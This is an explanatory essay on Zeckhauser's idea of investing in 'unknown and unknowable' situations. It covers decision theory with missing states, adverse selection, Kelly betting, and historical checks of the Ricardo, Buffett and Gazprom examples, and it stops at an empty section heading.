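# Zeckhauser's "Unknown and Unknowable": Deciding When the Possible Outcomes Cannot Be Listed

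## What is an "unknown and unknowable" situation, and why does ordinary decision theory stop there?

Decision theory studies how to choose well when the result depends on things outside the chooser's control. It usually starts from a list of "states of the world", each describing one way things could turn out, in all the detail that matters to the choice. In an "unknown and unknowable" (UU) situation, nobody can complete that list. The chooser therefore also lacks probabilities, because she cannot put odds on a state she has never thought of.

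The abbreviation comes from Richard Zeckhauser's *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable* (2006), an essay in *Capitalism and Society*. Zeckhauser is an economist at Harvard's Kennedy School with a second career in finance. Most of the essay is about money, but the problem also arises elsewhere. The economist Lawrence Summers replied in the same issue with *Comments on Richard Zeckhauser's Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable* (2006). He thought that invading Iraq, choosing a spouse and deciding how many children to have all involve the unknowable, and that standard decision theory offers little guidance on whom to marry or where to live.

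### The essay and its versions

The title goes back to Ralph Gomory, a mathematician and president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, who published "The Known, the Unknown and the Unknowable" in *Scientific American* in June 1995. Zeckhauser credits that essay as his inspiration. Gomory's complaint, as he puts it in *Thinking About Science*, a list of his own writings, is that we all learn what is known, rarely learn about what is not known, and "almost never learn about what is unknowable". Francis Diebold, an economist, told Knowledge at Wharton that the Wharton School ran a project on the same three categories with the Sloan Foundation. Zeckhauser presented his paper at a Wharton conference in January 2006, and his revised version, Zeckhauser (2010), is the last chapter of the book that came out of the project.

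Chapter 14 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* has nearly the same title, "The Unknown and the Unknowable", but is unrelated to the essay. The chapter argues that mystery is a feature of our map of the world, not of the world itself.

Zeckhauser's 2006 essay has eight pieces of advice, or "maxims", and the 2010 version has nine. He dropped the advice to put more capital into investments where the investor's advantage is larger, and added two maxims after the financial crash of 2008. Both new maxims are warnings against herding, where investors take comfort from each other's decisions although none of them has much information of their own. He thinks the danger is greatest when the basic structure of a market has changed. These changes shifted the lettering, so the rule about trading with a better-informed seller is Maxim E in 2006 and Maxim D in 2010.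 Greenbackd's *Eight Investment Maxims to Generate Extraordinary Returns* (2012), a blog summary, uses the old lettering. The 2010 text also writes "uU" instead of "UU".

In 2006 Zeckhauser ranked the fund manager Bill Miller with Warren Buffett among the few "lions" of finance because Miller had beaten the S&P 500 index for fifteen straight years, though he noted that Miller was 12% behind it for the current year. By 2010 the essay no longer mentioned Miller. This change is a small warning that unusual judgment is hard to recognise in advance, and the essay's advice depends heavily on recognising it.

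### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Suppose a woman has to catch a bus to an appointment. If she has ridden the route for years, she knows that the bus comes late about one morning in ten. Zeckhauser calls this risk, because she knows the possible states and their probabilities. If she moved to the town yesterday, she faces uncertainty, because she knows the bus may come on time, come late or not come at all, but not how likely each is. Finally, suppose she is in a country whose language she cannot read, and the stop has moved for a festival she has never heard of. She is then in ignorance, because her list of possibilities does not include the bus running on time from another street.

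Only someone other than the woman can describe the last case, because once she can name the festival, it is on her list of possible outcomes and she is back in uncertainty. Diebold, Doherty and Herring (2010), in *The Known, the Unknown, and the Unknowable in Financial Risk Management*, make the same point about the surge of legal claims over old asbestos injuries, an event that insurers could identify only in retrospect.

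Zeckhauser argues that each category requires more skills than the one before. Risk requires only portfolio optimization, the mathematics of mixing assets when the odds on their returns are known. Uncertainty also requires decision theory and, above all, a talent for judging probabilities. He thinks the best judges of probability would make the most money if investors faced nothing worse than uncertainty. Ignorance adds strategic inference, which means working out what other people know from what they do. The woman at the empty bus stop uses it if she notices the locals walking round the corner. Ideally, an investor facing ignorance also has a complementary skill, an ability or connection that makes an asset worth more to her than to other people.

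Sources disagree about how sharp the line is between uncertainty and ignorance. Diebold (2013) describes the known and the unknowable as the ends of "a smooth spectrum", with many of the most interesting cases in between. *Three Kinds of Not-Knowing*, a blog essay by Dubach, denies that there is any spectrum. You may have no idea whether a company will default, but "default" and "no default" are still the right categories, and more doubt about the odds never changes that. Both views seem to me to be readings of the same fact. A list of possible outcomes is either complete or incomplete, but nearly every real list leaves something out, and the omissions differ enormously in how much they matter.

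Zeckhauser's examples fall on both sides of that line. When he considers buying shares in Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, he asks which questions the investor has not thought of, and that is ignorance in the strict sense. In Buffett's sale of earthquake insurance in California, by contrast, the possible outcomes can be listed, because the losses either pass a threshold or do not. Zeckhauser presents the sale as a UU investment in the essay's abstract but lists it under uncertainty in his table of cases. Summers's looser wording, a range of outcomes that is "difficult to enumerate", fits the examples better than "unknowable" does.

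The two conclusions Zeckhauser calls dreary are that UU situations are widespread and inevitable, and that most investors handle them badly. Some of these situations hit a whole market, as the Asian financial crisis of 1997 did. Others concern one person, such as someone wondering whether anybody will move into 300 houses built ten miles west of the city. Any training investors have assumes known states and known probabilities, so they avoid UU situations where they can, often to protect themselves from criticism, and make serious mistakes where they can't. The two conclusions he calls positive are that unknowable situations have brought remarkably high returns and will continue to do so, and that there are systematic ways to think about them. Some losses will look foolish afterwards. He compares the investor to an engineer in an unknowable world, who is building bridges too strong if none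 of them ever falls down. At the end of the essay, he concedes that his evidence for the high returns is anecdotal and not "definitive data".

Zeckhauser thinks many UU situations deserve a third U, for "unique". Professional speculators like to have past cases to go on, and anyone whose job is at stake fears a bad result that looks reckless in hindsight, so both stay out and the price may fall. A corporate takeover bid may look unique to an outsider, who often cannot tell what is going on, but it doesn't count as unique because speculators have seen dozens of bids and will happily take positions in the next one.

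### What one missing state can do

The standard rule for choosing, expected utility, needs a list of states, a probability for each (adding up to 1), and a value for what each option brings in each state. The expected utility of an option is the sum of probability times value over the whole list:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The rule is to take the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a firm is considering a project that will be worth +100 if it sells, with probability 0.6, and −50 if it flops, with probability 0.4. Turning it down is worth 0. The project's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, which is more than 0, so the firm goes ahead.

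But the firm has overlooked a state in which the product injures people and the lawsuits cost it 1,000. Suppose this state has a probability of 0.05. The two listed states now share the remaining 0.95, so their probabilities shrink to 0.57 and 0.38, and the sum becomes 57 − 19 − 50 = −12, which means the firm should have declined. Its first calculation was arithmetically correct, but could not have revealed that a state was missing. Any probability of lawsuits above about 3.8% would have reversed the choice.

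A gap in the list does not always do this. If the missing state were worth −200, the project would still be worth 28, and if it were a windfall of +1,000, the project would be worth 88. But the firm cannot tell which sort of gap it has.

### Does decision theory hit the wall?

Zeckhauser writes that modern decision theory "hits the wall" at ignorance, because no one can sensibly assign probabilities to states that no one has identified. This is true of the standard theory, which takes the list of states as given and has no method for completing it. But the claim is too strong if it means that calculation has to stop, since Zeckhauser himself includes decision theory among the skills an investor needs in ignorance.

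The natural reply is to add a catch-all state, "something not on the list", which makes any list complete by definition. The firm may even be able to estimate its probability. If two of its last twenty projects ended in a way that nobody had planned for, 0.1 is a reasonable starting estimate. Zeckhauser's objection therefore holds for each unlisted state individually, but much less for all of them together.

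The value of the catch-all is much harder to estimate. At a probability of 0.05, the listed states contribute 38 to the project, so the firm should go ahead as long as "something else" is worth more than −760 on average. That average is hard to judge because the catch-all lumps together lawsuits, lucky discoveries and other things that have nothing in common except that the firm did not think of them, and the size of past surprises is a poor guide to the size of the next. The firm also needs a value for "something else" if it turns the project down. Suppose the unlisted event is a flood that costs 1,000 either way. That is worse than −760, but the project is still the better choice, because its expected value is −12 and that of declining is −50.

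Investors face an easier version of this problem than most people. A shareholder can usually lose no more than she put in. If the firm's loss could not exceed 50, the worst possible catch-all would take only 2.5 off the 38, and the project would still be worth doing despite any surprise of that probability. Money also puts outcomes on a common scale. Zeckhauser observes that investment deals commonly divide the proceeds according to how much money comes in, whatever events produced it, so an investor can guess at the distribution of returns without listing those events. Someone choosing a spouse has neither a limit on the possible loss nor a common scale for comparing outcomes.

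The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2014) address the value problem directly. They model a person who expects that she may discover consequences she cannot now imagine. From axioms about her choices, they derive a probability that she will make such a discovery and a utility for the undiscovered consequences, which may not even exist. Expected utility therefore extends somewhat past the limit Zeckhauser describes. But because the model infers this utility from her choices, it can help her choose consistently when she faces consequences she cannot imagine, and she still won't know how much she ought to fear them.

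Their earlier work deals with what happens after the discovery. Under the ordinary Bayesian rule, when evidence rules out a state, its probability is shared among the remaining states in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which developed a 2010 working paper of the same title, reverse this. A newly discovered state takes probability from the old ones in proportion to what they had, so the ratios among them stay the same. If the firm discovers the lawsuit and gives it a probability of 0.1, its old 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.54 and 0.36, still three to two, and the project's expected value drops to −64. The result rests on axioms that require, roughly, that learning of new possibilities should not change the person's preferences among the gambles she already understood.

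The rule does not tell the firm how to arrive at the 0.1. The fixed ratio may also be wrong. Suppose the firm thought of the lawsuit because a rival's similar product had just injured someone and stopped selling. That news affects the chance of a flop too, so the three-to-two ratio is no longer right. A defender can correctly answer that the firm should update on the news separately, as ordinary evidence, but in practice the new possibility and the evidence tend to arrive together. And the rule cannot help a firm that has not yet thought of the lawsuit.

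### Earlier writers on ignorance

The idea of ignorance predates Zeckhauser, and he does not claim it as his own. He credits the American economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Readers disagree about whether Knight's "uncertainty" includes missing states. Diebold, Doherty and Herring take it to mean known events without probabilities, and Zeckhauser cites Knight only for unknown probabilities. Dubach thinks Knight's book already contains the third category, ignorance. The British economist John Kay prefers to replace Knight's distinction with one between resolvable and "radical" uncertainty, and counts ignorance as one dimension of the latter. Both readings of Knight are understandable, because he defined uncertainty by whether people can measure it, and a person may be unable to measure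 the odds either because she has no data or because she can't list the possible outcomes.

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle was more explicit, decades before Zeckhauser. He pointed out that probabilities must add up to 1 over a complete list of outcomes, so anyone who knows her list is incomplete must reserve some probability for a "residual hypothesis" with no content. This is the same as the catch-all, and Shackle regarded it as a reason to give up probability. He proposed asking how surprised a person would be by each outcome, since degrees of surprise need not add up to anything. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz published a criterion for choice under "ignorance" in 1972, but they meant a known list of states with no information about the odds, which is Zeckhauser's uncertainty. Michael Smithson's *Ignorance and Uncertainty* (1989) gave a taxonomy of the ways people can fail to know.

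Knight had already argued that entrepreneurs earn their profits by bearing uncertainty that nobody can insure. Zeckhauser's contribution is the practical advice, especially the idea that an investor who cannot list all the possible outcomes can still ask whether the seller can.

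## When does Zeckhauser think it is sensible to bet on what nobody can foresee?

An investor who cannot list the possible outcomes cannot work out whether a price is fair. Zeckhauser advises her to ask instead whether the person on the other side of the deal knows more than she does. This is an easier question because she often has some evidence about it, even when she has almost none about the asset. When neither side can easily judge the probabilities, he thinks this comparison may be enough to decide whether to invest.

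He illustrates this with the musical *Guys and Dolls*. The gambler Sky Masterson's father warns him that a stranger will one day offer to bet that he can make the jack of spades jump out of a sealed deck and squirt cider in Sky's ear. The father cannot explain the trick, but he tells Sky to refuse because nobody offers such a bet without a reason. The same reasoning can favour a bet. The essay opens with the economist David Ricardo, who, as Zeckhauser tells it, bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo. Ricardo was no military analyst, but he knew that few people were bidding and that the seller was eager.

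There is some mathematics behind this. The mathematicians Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, imagine two people who put the chance of an event at, say, 20% and 30%. They bet at the midpoint, so that one sells the other contracts at 25 cents that pay a dollar if the event happens, and they trade more contracts the further apart their estimates are. If neither person is biased, the average gain to A is

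κ(σ_B² − σ_A²)/4

where σ² is the average squared error of each person's estimates and κ is the scale of the betting. Someone whose estimates typically miss by 10 percentage points therefore makes money from someone whose estimates miss by 20, although both are poor forecasters.

The result covers less than Zeckhauser needs. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences, which are common among his examples. And if an investor's error is as large as the other side's, her average gain is zero. To make money, she needs a price that is low because other buyers have stayed away, or an asset worth more to her than to the seller.

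### Who knows what

Zeckhauser sorts investments into two tables, one for uncertainty and one for ignorance. Combined, they look like this:

| | Others can judge it | Others cannot judge it either |
|---|---|---|
| **The investor can estimate the odds** | Tough market | The others are the suckers |
| **She cannot estimate the odds** | She is the sucker | Good bet if the price is right |
| **She does not even know the possible states** | Dangerous waters | Little competition |

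If everyone can estimate the odds, as in a large stock market, prices are fair on average and there is little to win. A big property developer in his home market may be able to estimate them when others can't, and he can usually tell when he has this edge. An investor who finds the odds hard to estimate when others find it easy should refuse to bet, because the other side may know more than she does. If the odds are hard for everyone to estimate, she can bet at a good enough price, as Buffett did when he insured California against earthquakes.

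Zeckhauser thinks the Buffetts and the Rothschilds made much of their money in the bottom right of the table. Most investors stay out because they dislike unknown odds, fear blame, and worry that the other side might know something, even when a careful look would show that this is very unlikely. He thinks a bet in the bottom left, where others know more than you, can also be sensible. Even an expert on Russia will know less about Gazprom than Russian insiders do. Their knowledge would be a danger to her if they were selling, but it can help her if they are buying too. So if she can bear the blame for a loss, and the insiders really are investing their own money, he thinks she should buy alongside them.

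It can be hard to tell which box you are in. One warning sign is a clever person who offers odds that are too good. Another is a sophisticated party who is willing to bet without knowing that you find the odds hard to estimate. He would normally want some private knowledge to protect himself, so he may have it. Zeckhauser admits that this reasoning about what the other person thinks can go on indefinitely.

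Zeckhauser expects high returns from investments with three features. The situation is unknowable, the investment requires a complementary skill and so is closed to the general market, and the party on the other side is unlikely to be better informed. Such investments are rare, and an investor usually cannot put as much money into them as she would like.

The complementary skill keeps competitors away and lets both sides gain from a trade. An empty lot, for example, may be worth much more to a developer than to its present owner. But if one person bets that the pound will rise and another that it will fall, neither has a skill that makes the pound worth more to him, and if both understand this, the less informed one should decline. The skill can be modest. Zeckhauser tells of a friend who moved into a rough part of Baltimore because she saw that the abandoned property next door could become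 a community garden and knew how to make that happen. Her house doubled in value in three years.

### A bidding problem that almost everyone gets wrong

Company A wants to buy Company T, which is drilling for oil. T is worth anything from 0 to 100 a share to its present owners, depending on what the drilling finds, with every value equally likely. It is always worth 50% more to A than to them. A has to make a single bid now, but T's owners will know the drilling result before they answer. How much should A bid?

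Zeckhauser credits the takeover problem to Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, but he seems to have the wrong paper. In that study, students bid for jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8, and the average winning bid was $10.01. According to Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, the takeover problem comes from a paper the same two researchers published in 1985.

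A's best bid is zero, because the owners will accept a bid only if T is worth that much or less to them. If they accept 60, T is worth 30 on average to them and 45 to A, so A loses 15 on average. For any bid B up to 100, T's average value when the owners accept is B/2 to them and 3B/4 to A, so A loses B/4 on average. Bidding more than 100 only adds to the loss. Most people overlook what acceptance implies about T's value. They reason that T is worth 50 on average to its owners and therefore 75 to A, so a bid of 60 should make a profit.

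Thaler reports that more than 90% of subjects made a positive bid, whether or not real money was at stake. Experience helps very little. In another experiment, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw after each one what the company had been worth and what they had made or lost, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

Zeckhauser concludes that people are very poor at taking account of the other party's decisions. That may be too narrow. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the seller. Their subjects made a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards with values from 0 to 99, under the same payment rules. Average bids in the different versions still ranged from 29 to 39, although the best bid was zero. Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble working out in advance what they would learn from a future event, such as a successful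 bid. When they rewrote a simpler version of the problem as a choice between lotteries, which made that step unnecessary, about 80% chose correctly. Before bidding, an investor can deliberately ask what she would learn if her bid were accepted.

Buying from somebody who knows the true value can also be profitable. Suppose that values run from 1 to 2 and the buyer bids 2. The seller always accepts, the asset is worth 1.5 to her on average and 2.25 to the buyer, and the buyer gains 0.25. The buyer does better here because even the worst asset is worth something. If the buyer has a 50% advantage and bids within the range of values, any bid below three times the lowest possible value makes money on average, and the best bid is twice that value. Charness and Levin ran their experiment with values from 20 to 119, so the best bid was 40. But an investor in a UU situation can seldom rule out that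 the asset is worthless. If the seller is sure to know the value, the investor's position is close to Company A's.

### Weighing an advantage against a better-informed seller

The seller may not know the value, however, and Zeckhauser has a formula that allows for this. Call the average value of the asset to the seller m, and let a be the advantage multiple, meaning how many times more the asset is worth to the buyer. An uninformed seller accepts any offer above m, and the buyer then gets something worth am on average. An informed seller accepts only when the asset is worth less to her than the offer. This leaves a fraction s of the average value, the selection factor, so the buyer gets ams. If p is the chance that the seller is informed, the asset is worth on average

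p × ams + (1 − p) × am = am[ps + (1 − p)]

and the buyer should make the offer if this is more than the price.

In the takeover problem, a is 1.5 and m is 50. For a bid of 60, s is 0.6, because the companies that informed owners will sell are worth 30 on average instead of 50. If the owners are certainly informed, the formula gives 75 × 0.6 = 45, so the bid loses 15, as before. If the chance that they are informed is only 0.2, the formula gives 75 × (0.12 + 0.8) = 69, so the bid makes a profit. The bid breaks even when this chance, p, is 0.5.

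This calculation treats an informed seller as if she always sold, but she sells at 60 only when the company is worth 60 or less to her, which is 60% of the time. Otherwise the buyer loses nothing. The expected gain from making the offer is therefore 15(1 − p) − 0.6 × 15p, or 15 − 24p, which is positive until p reaches 0.625. Whatever the numbers, ignoring the chance that she refuses gives too much weight to the case of the informed seller, which matters only when buying from her would lose money. This omission may lead a buyer to pass up a good offer, but it will never lead him to make a bad one.

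Zeckhauser notes that s depends on the size of the offer. In this example, a bid just above 50 is better than a bid of 60 because an uninformed owner would still accept it. The lower bid raises the formula's break-even p to about 0.67. A large advantage multiple helps even more. If values start at zero and are all equally likely, and the asset is worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the seller, the buyer makes money even when the seller knows the asset's exact value.

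The hardest number to estimate is m, because it is an average over all the possible states, including those nobody has listed. To estimate it, the investor again has to value the catch-all. If she is sure that the seller is as ignorant as she is, she can set p to zero, but she still needs am to exceed the price, so she has to estimate m anyway.

Asking the seller for information protects a buyer only if he knows what to ask about. Suppose that an asset is known to be worth between 1 and 100 and the seller can prove its value. A seller with an asset worth 100 will prove it. Buyers then know that any unproved asset is worth at most 99, so a seller with 99 proves it too, and so on down. In a UU situation, however, Zeckhauser argues that the seller can volunteer the good news and keep quiet about matters that have never occurred to the buyer. She can also offer an innocent reason for selling.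 For example, the developer of a half-built shopping centre may say that he has run out of money when he has really discovered that tenants don't want to come. A buyer with strong connections at Walmart may be right to take the risk anyway, because his advantage multiple is large.

### Sidecar investments and con men

Most people have neither a developer's skills nor Buffett's judgment, and Zeckhauser warns them not to imitate Buffett. He suggests a sidecar investment, which means investing on the same terms as someone who has the skill. He made one himself when he joined an advisory board at Tengion, a company trying to grow replacement organs from patients' own cells. He could not judge the science, but he had worked with the company's president before, and he could invest on the same terms as venture capital firms that had the expertise.

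His most detailed example is a letter that Davis Petroleum sent him in September 2005. Through a friend he held a small interest in a drilling site in Oklahoma, and Davis had bought out the managing partner. The company now proposed drilling a 17,000-foot well, which would cost an estimated $6.9 million if it came up dry and another $2.7 million to complete if it did not. He had fifteen days to choose between paying his share of the costs and giving up his interest in return for a small cut of the revenue. If he did not answer, he would lose the interest.

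Zeckhauser knew nothing about the geology, so he studied the offer. The letter gave almost no information and was not on letterhead. Davis did not need his money, but the law required the company to invite him. When he telephoned, the company's contact said that nobody could guess this well's chances, but that 20 to 25% of Davis's recent exploratory wells had succeeded and that the successful ones paid about 10 to 1. On those figures, each dollar would bring back at least two on average. Investors in the first well would also have the right to join later ones in the same field, presumably at better odds. The contact added, courteously, that Davis would be happy to take over his interest. It turned out that Zeckhauser would have received 1% of the revenue if he had agreed, against 76% if he invested. He concluded that Davis wanted to keep him out of a good investment, so he invested. In the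 2010 version of the essay, he reports that drilling had not yet begun.

Summers has little confidence in this advice. He grants that a sidecar is a great strategy with the right friends, but points out that most of what con men do is offer people a place in one, by persuading them that they have special access to a unique, high-payoff opportunity. He adds that to most observers a good UU investment looks the same beforehand as a fraud, or as an honest project that skilled promoters have oversold. His ideal partner brings you opportunities out of loyalty, but you feel no obligation to him. Few people have many partners like that, since family and friends may be loyal but are hard to refuse.

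In the abstract of the 2006 essay, Zeckhauser recommends investing only alongside people who are "both capable and honest". He observes that most swindles work because victims think they are getting a steal. Citing his work with the economist Iris Bohnet, he argues that people demand much better odds when a loss would come from another person's betrayal than when it would come from bad luck. Where betrayal is possible, the potential payoffs should therefore be unusually high. This advice helps only investors who can judge how likely betrayal is, which is hard to do when the con man is skilled.

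Summers suggests that a buyer first ask why the seller is offering terms that let the buyer earn more than the normal return. The seller may want to do the buyer a favour, need cash or need to spread his risks. If the buyer cannot find a compelling answer, Summers advises staying away. The Davis offer passes this test because the company was legally required to make it. A swindler could easily leave off the letterhead and sound reluctant on the telephone, but he would find it much harder to fake a legal duty. Gazprom is less clear because Summers doubts that most people could judge better than the market whether rich Russians were really buying and whether foreigners would get fair treatment.

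### How much to stake

An investor who has found a good bet must still decide how much to put into it. The best-known answer comes from J. L. Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction

W − (1 − W)/R

of one's capital, where W is the probability of winning and R is the amount won divided by the amount lost. With a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet, as in Zeckhauser's example, that is 0.6 − 0.4/1 = 0.2, or 20% of capital.

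The rule makes capital grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. Repeatedly staking 20% on this bet gives average growth of about 2% per bet. Staking 40% makes the capital shrink slightly, even though every bet is favourable, because recovering from a 40% loss takes a 67% gain. Overestimating the chance of winning does similar damage. If the true chance is 55%, the right stake is 10%, and staking 20% gives growth of about zero. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes the common precaution of betting only a fixed fraction of what the rule recommends.

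The economist Paul Samuelson (1979), in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, objected to the Kelly rule because not everybody wants the fastest long-run growth. The rule suits a person who values every doubling of her wealth equally, and somebody who is more afraid of losses should bet less. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the rule but accepts this point. He simulated 700 bets in a row, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake, and repeated the series 1,000 times with a starting sum of 1,000. In 166 of the runs, an investor following the rule ended with more than 100 times her money, but in the worst run she was left with 18. Staking half as much raised the worst result to 145, but only one run reached 100 times the starting sum.

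All of this assumes that the investor knows W and R. As *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) points out, gamblers and investors generally lack exact probabilities wherever there is a profit to make. For the Davis well, with a 20% chance of success and a payoff of 10 to 1, the rule recommends staking 12% of capital. If the true chance is 10%, it recommends 1%, and below about 9% it recommends nothing. The company itself called the well's odds impossible to guess, so nobody could have told these chances apart.

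Zeckhauser adds that even if the odds were known, tying up money would be a problem. Under the Kelly rule, an investor can ignore later opportunities because she will have her money back before the next bet. Most UU investments lock money up, often for an unknown time, so making one may prevent her from making another. Selling early is expensive. He estimates that a share in a property partnership with a few years left to run sells for about 30% less than its expected value. He is a principal in a firm that buys such shares. The sellers' need for cash is one of the answers that would satisfy Summers.

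## Have bets on the unknowable paid off?

Zeckhauser's evidence that unknowable situations bring high returns consists of stories about investors, most prominently David Ricardo and Warren Buffett. Both men made money, but the records suggest that Ricardo made much less than the essay says, mostly by other means, and that Buffett had a rival for his deal.

### Ricardo's Waterloo bonds

Zeckhauser writes that Ricardo "allegedly" made £1 million on the bonds he bought before Waterloo, roughly half of what he owned when he died. *David Ricardo, the Stock Exchange, and the Battle of Waterloo* (Parys, 2020) checks this claim against price records, letters and Bank of England ledgers, and traces the million to a *Sunday Times* obituary that also got Ricardo's age wrong. Ricardo left between £675,000 and £775,000 in 1823, and his well-documented later investments show no sign that he lost a fortune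 between Waterloo and his death.

Ricardo is unlikely to have made a million pounds, because prices did not rise enough. The British government launched the loan on 14 June 1815, four days before Waterloo, as a package of bonds for which subscribers paid £100. The package closed at 104¾ on 21 June. Official news of the victory reached London just before midnight, and the package closed at 108 the next day. Subscribers could pay in ten monthly instalments, so a speculator who had paid only the first £10 would have doubled his money if the price rose to 110. To make a million this way, Ricardo would have needed a million pounds to subscribe for £10 million of bonds, and he would have had to sell them all above 110 without pushing the price down. He could have lost everything if Napoleon had won. According to another contractor's notebook, Ricardo and his partners took only about 13% of the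 £24 million loan of 1814.

Ricardo told his friend Thomas Malthus in a letter of 27 June that he had sold part of his holding at a premium of 3 to 5 percent. The premium was above 7 percent as soon as the market opened on the news, so he must have sold before the news arrived. Another friend, Hutches Trower, waited and got 10 percent. In the same letter, Ricardo ranked another source of profit first. He had sold government bonds before the loan and replaced them at a much lower price. According to a calculation published in 1815, which Parys cites, the bonds in the loan package had a market value of about £107.50 on 8 June, and subscribers paid £100 for them six days later. With a discount for early payment, a contractor who made this switch gained about 10 percent without having to predict who would win the battle.

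Zeckhauser is partly right. The government needed money for the war, few groups could afford to bid, and all eight loans that Ricardo helped to contract for opened above the issue price. But fear of the unknown does not seem to be the main reason for the lack of competition. In 1812 three groups of financiers made a joint offer, and the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, disliked this enough to refuse their first two proposals. In 1815 two groups bid, and their bids were identical.

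Contractors could also lose money. Ricardo's group bid for the 1810 loan, but Abraham Goldsmid and the Baring family's group won it. The loan fell more than 6 percent below its issue price, and Goldsmid, who was already depressed, killed himself. Ricardo's run of good loans was therefore partly due to losing this auction.

### Buffett and the California earthquake

Zeckhauser heard about Buffett's deal at a 1996 conference attended by the main consultant to the California Earthquake Authority, the state's earthquake insurance fund. The Authority wanted to buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover $1 billion of losses once total losses passed $5 billion. It offered a premium of about five times the expected claims, but New York's financial firms had turned it down. Zeckhauser and his dinner companions were keen but had nowhere near $1 billion. A couple of days later they learned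 that Buffett had taken the whole amount. In Zeckhauser's formula, the advantage multiple was 5 and the chance that the other side knew more was close to zero, because nobody has inside information about earthquakes.

Independent accounts agree that the price was high. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999) reports that Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, agreed to pay up to $1.05 billion over four years in return for about $113 million a year. A catastrophe-modeling firm put the chance of a claim at 1.7% a year, which made the premium 6.3 times the expected loss. *Buffett bets Mother Nature* (Wian, 1996) gave larger figures when the news broke: $1.5 billion of cover, a $590 million premium and a $7 billion threshold. Berkshire never had to pay. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that the Authority had paid only $3.5 million in claims since December 1996, far below either threshold.

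The absence of a claim is weak evidence that the bet was good. The four premiums totalled 43% of the most Berkshire could lose, so they would have been no better than fair if the chance of a total loss over the four years had been 43%. Even at those odds, Berkshire would have had a 57% chance of paying no claim, compared with 93% on the modelled odds. In *Warren Buffett’s 1997 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett wrote that "we were lucky in our super-cat insurance business", meaning insurance against very large catastrophes.

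A better argument for the bet is that Buffett did not need to know the odds precisely. He only had to believe that the chance of a payment was well below 43%. This was not a very hard judgment, because, as Wian reported, only an earthquake bigger than the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles would have triggered a payment. Buffett told shareholders that he did not know the odds, and he called the precision of computer models "a chimera". Zeckhauser quotes this with approval, although his own claim that the premium was five times the expected loss depends on an estimate of those odds. Buffett could also afford to be wrong, since he put the worst likely loss after tax at less than 3% of Berkshire's book value.

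Other investors might also have taken the risk. Froot reports that California had chosen a bank to sell a catastrophe bond, which pays investors high interest but takes their money if the catastrophe happens. Just as the bank was about to get the job, Berkshire offered a lower price. The bond might have failed to sell, but when the insurer USAA sold a similar bond against hurricanes the next year, investors asked for about three times as much as was on offer. Buffett's advantage was that he could commit a billion dollars quickly and alone, without the legal costs of a new kind of bond.

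### How the other investments turned out

Ricardo's bet was not really made in ignorance, since the main outcomes of a battle are easy to list. Neither was the earthquake deal, which Zeckhauser's own table lists under uncertainty. The examples that fit ignorance better have a mixed record.

Gazprom shares stood at 33.60 in January 2006, when Zeckhauser proposed buying them. They rose above 60 in spring 2008 and then collapsed along with oil prices and the Russian stock market. An investor who sold at the peak made almost 80%, but the essay's only advice on when to sell was to get out if Russia began to change the conditions for foreigners. That advice would not have helped in 2008, because the trouble came from oil prices, a risk that any list would have included. It mattered much more in March 2022, when the London Stock Exchange suspended trading in Gazprom's depositary receipts shortly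 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Tengion, the organ-growing company in which Zeckhauser invested alongside venture capitalists, went into liquidation at the end of 2014. Citigroup did much better. At the end of 2005 it led a group's winning bid of about $3 billion for 85% of the Guangdong Development Bank, a Chinese state bank full of bad loans. Zeckhauser thought that neither the other bidders nor the Chinese government knew what the bank was worth. Citigroup itself ended up with 20%, which it sold to the insurer China Life in 2016 for about $3 billion, roughly what the group had bid for 85%.

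Zeckhauser was on the selling side in the case that best fits the idea of a missing state. He sat on the board of Recovery Engineering, a maker of water purifiers, when it was up for sale in 1999. Gillette first bid $27 a share and Procter & Gamble $22. The sellers' bank told Procter & Gamble to improve its offer substantially, so it bid $34 in the final round, but Gillette did not return. The board later learned that Gillette had financial difficulties that it had not yet made public. The surprise benefited the sellers at the expense of Procter & Gamble, which had raised its bid by more than half to beat a rival that was no longer bidding.

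### What a list of winners leaves out

A handful of outcomes like these is too few to give an average return, and the famous cases are even less useful, since they are in the essay because they succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 people each stake their savings on a venture that has a 5% chance of paying ten times the stake and otherwise pays nothing. On average they lose half their money, but people write about the 50 or so who end up with ten times what they had.

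Zeckhauser's footnotes mention some of the losers. The Rothschilds multiplied their money eightfold between 1814 and 1828, often by betting on unknowable situations, while the competing Baring brothers lost capital. Victor Niederhoffer, a former business partner whose original methods Zeckhauser admires, lost his first fortune in the Asian crisis of 1997, when the Thai baht collapsed.

A long record can mislead too. The essay notes that hedge funds returned almost 14% on average from 1987 to 2007, then lost about 20% in 2008. Likewise, insurers that cover rare disasters have good years until a disaster comes. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the California Earthquake Authority collected $7.81 billion in premiums from 1996 to 2013 and paid $4.3 million in losses, but one large earthquake could use up many years of premiums.

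Zeckhauser replies that the news is biased the other way. Newspapers report foreclosures and crashes, but rarely the thousands of people whose land or small business slowly became valuable. The United States had 2.5 million millionaires at the end of 2004, not counting housing wealth, and he thinks many of them benefited from events nobody could foresee. This is plausible, but counting more of the winners still leaves out the people who made the same bets and lost.

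### Are long shots good value?

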